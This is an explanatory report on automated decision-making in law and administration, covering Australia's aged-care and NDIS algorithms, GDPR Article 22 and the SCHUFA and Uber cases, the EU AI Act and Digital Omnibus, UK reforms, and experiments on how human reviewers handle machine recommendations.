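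The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains that the investigation did not test whether the clinical results were correct or count the wrong ones. The department pointed to its 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 later assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm, but the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that officials had failed to understand important parts of the legal framework they had written, and perhaps still did not understand them.

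### Consistency as a defence

The government removed the override on purpose, and its reason, consistency, is worth taking seriously. Discretion lets a good assessor account for something the form missed, but it also means that two assessors can give the same woman different amounts of money, perhaps because one is more sympathetic or her daughter argues well. Since the budget is limited, an unjustified increase for one person may leave another waiting longer. The department promises in its papers that people with similar characteristics and needs will get the same funding.

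Human judgement still affects what goes into the program, however, and two assessors can score the same woman's memory or mobility differently. The department seems to accept this, since it has blamed assessors' entries for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Removing the override makes the last step consistent, but scores from the interview still vary, and nobody later in the process can correct for that.

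Treating like cases alike also requires deciding which facts make them alike. Two people may have identical scores even though one has a disease that will put her in a wheelchair by spring. If the form leaves out the disease, the rule will treat them the same, but neither family would consider that equal treatment.

An override could still make things worse overall. Suppose 100 people all need level 5, and the algorithm wrongly puts ten of them on level 4. Assessors with an override correct eight of those ten, but they also mistakenly raise 12 of the other 90 to level 6. The number of wrong results rises from 10 to 14, but only two people get less care than they need, instead of ten. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to underfund someone than to overfund them, and on how accurate assessors are when they disagree with the tool. The department had published no figures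 on assessors' accuracy in such cases, and forbidding overrides was unlikely to produce any.

It could have found a middle course between a binding algorithm and unlimited discretion by treating the result as a starting point, requiring written reasons for any change, and comparing override rates between assessors to find those who were too lenient. Its software already asked for reasons, and its staff planned to monitor overrides. Consistency is a good reason to supervise assessors closely, but a weak reason to forbid them to correct a result they can show is wrong.

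### The fight over restoring the override

In mid-2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, over the governing Labor Party's opposition. The bill would let assessors override the tool when they believed it had underestimated someone's needs or priority. Because assessors could only raise an assessment, the change would increase costs, which may help explain the government's resistance. The bill still had to pass the lower house when iTnews reported on it in July. By then, Egan (2026) had reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae had promised the government would introduce its own mechanism.

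That mechanism is narrow. Ageing Australia welcomed the plan but described it as covering results that are "clearly incorrect". The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and has promised to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. The Ombudsman went further and recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision whenever a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation.

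In late November 2026, a Senate committee's interim report also called for a change in the law to let a clinician step in during the assessment. The committee extended its inquiry to November 2027, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. So for now, an assessor who thinks the level is wrong cannot change it.

### Automating discretion itself

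The aged care scheme took away officials' discretion and automated what was left. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities, would instead let computers exercise discretion.

iTnews reports that the bill allows computer systems to make an "evaluative determination", which its explanatory memorandum defines to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The last of these reads like an answer to *Pintarich*. If a court insists on a mental process, Parliament can declare that a computer has had one.

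The government's argument is strongest for routine claims with clear criteria, where an official mostly adds delay. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher accept that point in their article for the University of Technology Sydney (2026). But they object that the bill goes well beyond such claims and would allow automated decisions about what support a person needs. It would also remove the ordinary internal review by a more senior officer for automated decisions. The head of the agency could intervene instead, but only at their own discretion. They note that in immigration, officials use similar powers only in highly exceptional cases.

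This is very different from what the same party promised in 2023. Bill Shorten, then the responsible minister, said automation would continue but criticised the previous government for taking "the human element out of it" (iTnews, *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*). At that time, an official could modify a computer-generated plan and had to sign it off.

The bill met strong opposition in Senate hearings and thousands of submissions. World Socialist Web Site's *Australia* (2026), a hostile account from the far left, saw a committee's interim report around the start of July as a sign that Labor would push the bill through anyway. By September, Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) described changes to the NDIS that will make recipients rely on automated processes for some entitlements. Chaney does not say whether the clause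 on evaluative determinations remained as drafted.

German law starts from the opposite position. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A *margin of assessment* is an official's freedom to judge whether a vague legal term, such as "suitable", fits the case. Another section requires authorities that use automation to consider relevant facts a person raises that the automated process would have missed. The NDIS bill's evaluative determinations would fail the general test in section 35a. For social benefits, however, Germany allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case individually.

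The general German rule against automating discretion is clear and easy to apply, but it protects people only where the law gives officials discretion, and a government can satisfy it by removing that discretion first. The Aged Care Rules more or less did that, so the IAT might well have satisfied the German rule.

### Australia's proposals for a general law

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government and a body to monitor and audit that automation. The government accepted both recommendations in 2023. In July 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework as one of five AI safety priorities, although it had already consulted the public on the subject.

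Kate Chaney lost patience and introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, much as the German rule does, though with exceptions. It would also require risk assessments, explanations for the people affected and a public register of systems, with the Ombudsman as auditor. High-risk systems would need a human override, and this requirement could apply even to a scheme like the IAT, which leaves no room for discretion. For the override to work, staff would need the legal power to depart from the system's result as well as a technical means of doing so.

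In a speech reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Kate Chaney said that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently, and free public servants for the cases that need judgement. But in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she complains that the government waits for a scandal and then repairs one system at a time. The aged care fix, for instance, would do nothing for someone with the same problem in the NDIS.

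The government is unlikely to support Chaney's bill, since it is working on its own safeguards. On 5 November the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, published *Computer Says No*, which warned that Australia risked repeating Robodebt. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports that the paper's eight recommendations include compulsory audits, a public list of systems and an independent regulator with the power to investigate. Chaney's bill was still before the lower house at that point. The government had closed its consultation in January 2025 but had still not said when it would publish a draft.

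## When European and British law treats a decision as automated

Administrative law controls officials because statutes give them their powers. It rarely helps people refused a loan by a bank or drivers locked out of Uber's app, because companies need no statutory power to make those decisions. European data protection law applies to companies as well as public bodies. Its main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 right that Bygrave compared to a house of cards.

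Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its three exceptions cover much of what lenders and governments want to do.

### What counts as an automated decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the EU's Court of Justice reads the word broadly. Stopping Ruth Adler's benefit is plainly a decision. Giving her a fraud score of 71 may also be one, under the Court's reasoning in a case about credit scores.

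The word "solely" in Article 22 is harder to interpret. If one employee's click were enough to take a decision outside the article, any company could avoid the rule by having someone click to approve each decision. European regulators therefore ask for meaningful human involvement, by someone who has actually considered the case. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) includes the same test in its definition of an automated decision. A decision can count as automated even when the software is as simple as Robodebt's.

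A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, as when an agency stops a benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. A program that recommends films has no such effect. A driver's two-day suspension, or an insurance quote 15% higher than a neighbour's, is harder to classify.

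Article 22 applies only if a decision meets all of these conditions. An organisation can easily argue that one is missing, either because an employee took part or because the effect was minor.

### The exceptions and the safeguards

Even when Article 22 applies, an organisation may take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

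The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. Regulators have read it strictly: automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work. A shop offering credit at the checkout at two in the morning can argue that no customer would wait for an underwriter. A bank that takes a week over each mortgage has a weaker case, since somebody could read the file in that time. An employer with 20,000 applications for ten jobs is somewhere in between.

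If Ruth's agency were in the EU, it would rely on a law passed by the legislature. That law would have to authorise the automation and include "suitable measures" to protect her.

Consent has to be free as well as explicit. A job applicant who must tick a box before the employer will look at her application has not chosen very freely, so regulators are generally sceptical of consent that workers give to employers.

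Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these minimum rights for decisions authorised by law, so the legislature must choose suitable ones. Ruth might therefore have a weaker claim to a human reviewer against the state than against her bank.

An organisation also cannot base a solely automated decision on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the agency had used Ruth's diagnosis to calculate her fraud score, an ordinary authorising law would not have been enough.

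These safeguards generally apply after the decision has taken effect. A lender covered by the contract exception can refuse an applicant on Monday and, if she asks, give her a human reviewer the following week.

### A ban, or a right to object

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids these decisions outright or only lets people object to them. Its wording and placement support the second view. It uses the word "right", and it is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, immediately after the right to object to other uses of one's data.

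The exceptions support reading the rule as a ban. People who fall under the contract exception can already ask for a human to intervene. If everyone else also had to ask, the main rule would give them little more than the exception does, and it would hardly be an exception. The consent exception would also be nearly useless, since an organisation would hardly need explicit consent for something it could do anyway until the person complained.

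Whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a right to object or a ban affects how many decisions a company must answer for. Suppose a delivery company's software removes 1,000 couriers, no exception applies, and 50 of them object. If Article 22 is a right to object, the company has to answer only for how it treated those 50. If it is a ban, the company broke the law 1,000 times, including against couriers who never found out that a program had removed them.

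The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, and that an organisation can breach it even if nobody invokes it.

### Credit scores and the SCHUFA judgment

That ruling came in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reference agency. SCHUFA uses personal data to calculate the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells this score to lenders.

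A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It also said that it only gave its customers information, and that they made the actual decisions. The regional data protection regulator took no action against SCHUFA, and the applicant went to court.

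Under SCHUFA's argument, the only organisation that could explain the score would have had no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, but the bank decided about the loan and could say that an employee had been involved. Even if the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, the bank could not explain the score, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

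The Court closed this gap by treating the score as the decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, continue or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the choice had in effect been made before a bank employee looked at the application.

The Court did not say how strongly a lender has to draw on a score for the score to count as an automated decision. One bank might refuse 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 600, while another refuses 55 because it also looks at savings and employment. On the Court's reasoning, the same score would probably be an automated decision when the agency sends it to the first bank, but perhaps not when it goes to the second. The agency's legal duties therefore depend on how its customers use the score, which it may not know. The agency can ask them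 or set conditions in its contracts, but an applicant can do neither.

SCHUFA could still rely on an exception if one applied. The German court doubted that the national law on credit scoring was a valid authorisation, and the Court of Justice left that question for the German court to decide.

The same reasoning may well reach companies that score job applicants or tenants for others. If a contractor calculated Ruth's score of 71 and the agency's staff approved every recommendation at 70 or above, the contractor could hardly say it had only supplied information.

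### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about its drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator CNIL, the case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European base in Amsterdam. The authority had already fined Uber twice in this matter, €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million for sending their data outside the EU.

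The decision covers events in Europe between 2018 and 2022. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes what set off the deactivations and how Uber responded.

| Trigger | What happened to the account | Regulator's view | Uber's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, such as needless detours or accepting trips without meaning to complete them | Temporary deactivation | Automated, with no human involved | Usually brief, and a person reviewed any permanent removal |
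| Low customer ratings | Temporary and sometimes permanent deactivation | Automated, with no human involved | Uber never automated permanent removals |

Uber defends its suspensions for suspected fraud as short, which bears on whether they significantly affected drivers. According to the CNIL, regulators thought they did because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides and so earns nothing. Even a short suspension can cost a driver the week's rent. On ratings, the two sides disagree about whether a person took part before Uber permanently removed a driver, a factual question that a court can settle from Uber's records.

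The regulator found that a warning, adequate information and human involvement were missing. Uber says that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. But the chance to dispute a decision afterwards is one of the safeguards that a company must provide when an exception applies. It does not create an exception or make a program's decision a human one.

In an earlier case brought by drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in certain decisions to deactivate accounts for alleged fraud.

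Uber's best argument is that the fine is too large for the number of drivers affected. The company says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If all five years were similar, the total would be about 630, and the fine would be roughly €1.3 million per driver. But that count leaves out drivers whom Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud, who may be far more numerous. The argument also holds only if a fine should match the harm. The GDPR sets the maximum at 4% of a company's worldwide turnover so that fines deter large companies, and the authority based this one on Uber's turnover for 2025.

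The drivers receive none of the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. Uber has said it will appeal, so the strong decision in the drivers' favour is not yet final, six years after the complaint. Sterling points out that courts often reduce or overturn such fines after years of argument.

### A stricter rule for platform workers

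The EU has since adopted a simpler rule for people like these drivers. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform. The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees.

Unlike Article 22, the rule has no exception for contracts or consent. It also explicitly covers suspensions, so a platform can't avoid it by arguing that a suspension was too short to be significant. If the rule had applied to Uber in 2021, the dispute would mostly have been about whether a person made each decision.

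If a thief has taken over a driver's account and is picking up passengers, the platform needs to block it within seconds, so under the directive it would need staff on duty at all hours. A reviewer with 200 alerts on her screen may also approve whatever the program recommends. To prevent this, the directive requires that the people who oversee these systems have the training and authority to override them, and it protects them from dismissal for doing so.

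A directive does not usually bind companies until a country writes it into national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to do this. A driver in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform, so for now she has to rely on Article 22, with its exceptions.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates AI systems and the organisations that use them, and it does not forbid solely automated decisions. The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* uses, which include sorting job applications, managing and dismissing workers, scoring people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets essential public benefits.

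Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The person in charge should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. She should also be aware of automation bias, a psychological effect of a kind that statutes rarely name.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The organisations must also follow the builder's instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them. A separate article provides for explanations of such decisions.

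A company can comply with both articles without anyone reviewing an individual case before the decision takes effect. One trained supervisor might watch a dashboard while a program refuses 5,000 loan applications a day. She can stop the program if refusals suddenly double, so there is human oversight, but each refusal is still solely automated under the GDPR and the lender needs an exception. The two laws fit together reasonably well here, since a supervisor is more likely to notice a fault that affects thousands of people and a reviewer one that affects a single applicant. Experiments can measure how often each of them succeeds.

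The AI Act also covers fewer systems than Article 22 of the GDPR. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so Articles 14 and 26 would probably not have applied to Robodebt's income averaging, although Article 22 would have.

None of the high-risk duties are in force yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wanted more time because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) records that negotiators agreed on an amendment on 7 May and that Parliament approved it on 16 June. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Most of the high-risk duties, including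 those on human oversight, now start on 2 December 2027.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The amendment to the AI Act was one half of a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The other half, usually known as the Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR and is still under negotiation.

The Commission wants to replace the opening of Article 22. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes this as a move away from a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Under the new text, an organisation could take a solely automated decision with significant effects only if it was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

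"Forbidden except in these three cases" and "allowed only in these three cases" permit the same decisions on their face. But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they would have less reason to do so if the text no longer contained the right. A person who complains that a company infringed her right is also in a somewhat different position from one who complains that it failed to meet a condition.

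The Commission's other change, which would matter more in daily practice, would let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The bank that spends a week on each mortgage could then automate its refusals, even though its underwriters could read the files.

The Council of the EU has been more cautious. Its first draft dropped the restructuring of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed this change. In April the governments brought back a milder amendment. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), says that several governments had asked for the amendment and that it "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The April draft kept the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions.

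The Council kept the Commission's point about contracts but moved it to a *recital*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Recital 38 of the Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), states that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also have taken it. It also states that the company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

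Judges use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override the articles. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours looser rules, complains that much of what survives of the Commission's GDPR reforms has ended up in recitals and regulators' guidance. For Article 22, this would mean that companies could cite a favourable recital in court, but the judge might not follow it. It would still loosen the rule, because the strict reading of "necessary" comes largely from regulators' guidance, not the article's text.

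The governments were supposed to agree on their position in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, by the industry group AAVIT. The governments reached agreement on 21 October, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Summaries of the agreed mandate, such as the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, concentrate on personal data, AI and cookies. The June draft is therefore a guide to what the governments want for Article 22, though they had four months to adjust its wording.

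Parliament has to agree on its own position before the final negotiations can start (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and it had not done so by late October. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft that, according to MLex, largely preserves an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions (*Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). By GDPR-OMNIBUS's count, members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes (*Data Privacy Ranking*). The privacy group noyb, which is campaigning against the package, expects most of the centre-right to favour looser rules and the centre-left to defend the present ones, and says the far right has increasingly opposed the proposals (cited in The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, 2026). With Parliament divided like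 this, the Council's version of Article 22 looks more likely to survive than the Commission's, though neither is law.

### Britain's version

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but has since relaxed the limits on automated decisions further than the Commission now proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that generally permit solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. These rules have been in force since February 2026.

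A British company no longer has to fit a decision into one of the three exceptions. It can usually rely on its *legitimate interests*, a general ground that lets a company use personal data for a good reason unless the person's own interests override it. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data, so they might protect Ruth if her diagnosis had affected her score.

| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | UK law |
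|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Forbidden, with three exceptions | Allowed only in the same three cases | Allowed, with tighter limits on sensitive data |
| Contract ground when a person could also decide | Doubtful | Available | Rarely needed |
| Legitimate interests as a ground | No | No | Yes |
| Human intervention on request | Yes, for contract and consent | Yes, for contract and consent | Yes |

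The safeguards are similar to those in the GDPR, and in one way broader. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her respond to it, have a human intervene if she asks, and allow her to contest the result. These duties also apply to public bodies, so unless an exemption applied, a British agency could not lawfully leave Ruth with an official who agreed with her but could not restore her payment.

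The Act also puts into law the test of meaningful human involvement that EU regulators had developed in guidance, and it lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful. This gives companies more certainty than guidance does, but a future minister could use the power to set a low standard.

The gap that the SCHUFA judgment closed in EU law may have reopened in Britain. The Court of Justice gave the judgment after the UK had left the EU's legal system, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. A British credit reference agency could still argue that it only supplies a score and that the lender makes the decision.

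### Looser or tighter rules

One argument for looser rules is that people would get decisions sooner. If a program can approve a loan correctly in a minute, requiring an underwriter costs money and delays everyone, including applicants who would prefer a fast decision to human review. The Council's June draft gives greater legal certainty as the reason for its change on contracts, and companies do need to know what "necessary" means before they build a system that depends on it.

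A ban may also encourage companies to hire someone to approve a program's results so that they can call the process human. The British approach weakens that incentive by letting companies admit that a decision is automated. They still have some reason to add a token reviewer, because the safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions and a company with a reviewer can claim that it owes nobody an explanation or a second look. The ICO's talks with employers suggest that some will make this claim sincerely.

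Supporters of tighter rules argue that automated decisions can harm people before they have a chance to complain. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said of the Uber drivers that "from one moment to the next they no longer had any income". A review three weeks later may restore a driver's account, but the driver will still have been without that income when rent was due.

Safeguards that people have to request also fail to protect those who don't request them. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1,000 loans, 50 of the applicants contest the refusal, and a careful reviewer reverses 40 of those decisions. The company can report that 80% of challenges succeed, while 960 people still have no loan. A much larger share of people responded in the Robodebt pilots, and the scheme still went badly wrong. A ban does not depend on victims coming forward, but it needs a regulator with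 the will and the staff to enforce it.

Trade unions have a related worry. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the EU package would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers had used those rights to find out how the company's software treated them. The Council has limited some of the damage. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a new exemption from the duty to inform people about the use of their data would not apply to employment or to dealings with public authorities.

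The wording of the law may matter less than both sides think. Article 22 was in force in its strict form for most of the period when Uber was deactivating these drivers, and a fine took another four years. Truth on the Market argues, from the other side of the debate, that changing the wording without changing enforcement would achieve less than reformers hope, and the Uber case lends some support to this.

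In 1992 the Commission suggested automating approvals but not refusals, but neither it nor the British government has taken up the idea. Under such a rule, a lender that would approve 8,000 of 10,000 applications could answer most people in a minute, and its underwriters would have to read only the other 2,000 files. This would cost more than full automation, and it would help only if the underwriters were willing to disagree with the score.

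## What human reviewers do with machine recommendations

European law treats human involvement as a safeguard, and the Australian senators who voted to restore the override in aged care hoped assessors would serve much the same purpose. Whether a reviewer helps depends on how often she notices wrong results and how often she overturns right ones. In experiments with doctors, bankers, recruiters and judges, reviewers have often added less than the law assumes.

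### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. An official who reviews them all corrects 30% of the errors, leaving 700, but also overturns 5% of the 9,000 correct decisions, adding 450 new errors. The total is now 1,150, so her review has raised the error rate from 10% to 11.5%.

Call the system's error rate *e*, the share of errors she catches *c*, and the share of correct results she wrongly overturns *f*. The error rate after review is

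e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Review lowers the error rate only if *c* is greater than f × (1 − e) / e. With these numbers, that is 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.1, so she would have to catch more than 45% of the errors. This means more than half of her overrides have to be right, but only 300 of the 750 were. An agency can check whether most overrides are right by re-examining a sample of them, even if it doesn't know how often the system errs.

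As a system improves, the same reviewer finds it harder to help, because the system makes fewer errors for her to catch and more correct recommendations that she might wrongly overrule.

| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Correct results she overturns | Share of errors she must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | More than 20% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | More than 45% |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | More than 95% |
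| 2% | 200 | 490 | Even 100% is too few |

The model treats all errors as equally bad, but often some are worse than others. If all 10,000 decisions stopped someone's benefit, as in Ruth Adler's case, the reviewer restored payments to 300 people who deserved them and 450 who did not. Those reversals still do more good than harm if cutting off an honest claimant is more than one and a half times as bad as paying a dishonest one, and many people would say it is far worse than that.

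She would also do better with fewer files. Suppose the system can pick out 2,000 doubtful cases that contain 800 of the 1,000 errors, and she reviews only those. She corrects 240 errors and adds 60, so the total falls to 820, or 8.2%. But this works only if the system flags the right cases, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, doubts that systems can do this reliably. According to its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), many systems cannot assess the limits of their own abilities, and some have no way to hand a case to a person even when they detect high uncertainty.

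### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias affects experts as well as novices. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment, published in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. In another experiment, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI help. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites its finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI. This share does not show whether they made more or fewer errors with the AI than without it.

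Those doctors could at least examine the scan for themselves, but many reviewers have no independent information. If Ruth's official sees only the deposit and the score of 71, he can repeat the program's reasoning but has nothing to test it against. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in 1983. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator cannot follow the machine's calculations as they happen, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

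Explanations can make reviewers' decisions worse, even though they seem the obvious remedy. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. Other researchers have found that explanations reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have a reason to care about the answer. The difference may be whether an explanation gives the reviewer something to check. An official who reads "Unexplained deposit on 3 May" might phone Ruth, whereas "unusual account activity" gives the official nothing specific to check and only makes the score more convincing.

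Reviewers can't use even good information if they have no time to read it. The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to flag claims for tests and procedures that it did not cover for the patient's diagnosis. A Cigna doctor then signed the refusals. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors signed them in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

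Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. That last point is fair, but a patient may still have to pay for a test she has already had. If matching codes is as simple as Cigna says, a doctor may have little to add, but then the company should call the refusals automated, because nobody can exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds.

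Managers can also make it harder for reviewers to disagree with a system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes a less obvious pressure. If reviewers in a busy office have to justify disagreeing with the system but not agreeing with it, they gradually come to accept its recommendations by default.

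A high rate of agreement does not prove that reviewers defer too readily to a system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Perfect reviewers would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was right 95% of the time. The figure is worrying only if the system is wrong in more than 5% of cases, or if the officers rejected recommendations that were correct.

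### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers then trained models to predict these results from facts such as age, education and income. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality, while a "generic" model included them and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

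Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic model. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

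Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They somewhat favoured women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair model, and discriminated against women with the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

Yet participants ignored much of the advice. Even when a model clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The models had trained on the same pool of applicants they graded, so their advice was probably better than a real employer would get.

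Reviewers who reject much of a system's advice can still pass on its bias. If a tool changed one choice in 20, an individual recruiter would find the effect hard to notice, but it would change 500 of every 10,000 choices.

The researchers had also feared that prejudiced people would override a fair model selectively, using its recommendations as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely. They found that people's own preferences affected their choices, but no more with an AI than without one. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that organisations should monitor the results of the whole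 process, including the overrides, instead of relying on individual overseers.

### Judges with risk scores

In the bail trials, judges decided real cases. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the PSA before deciding whether to demand cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

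A judge's mistakes in such cases are hard to count because, if she demands bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if she had released him without it. Random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 defendants would behave well if released, though the researchers don't know this number. Without the PSA, the judge releases 500 of these 700, and with it she releases 520. The researchers can count both because they can see how released defendants behave. Since the two groups are alike on average, each contains about the same number of defendants who would behave well, so the PSA must have prevented unnecessary bail for about 20 of them.

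In the real trial, the judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations in about 30% of cases when she did not see the PSA and about 24% when she did. Seeing it did not make her decisions significantly more accurate.

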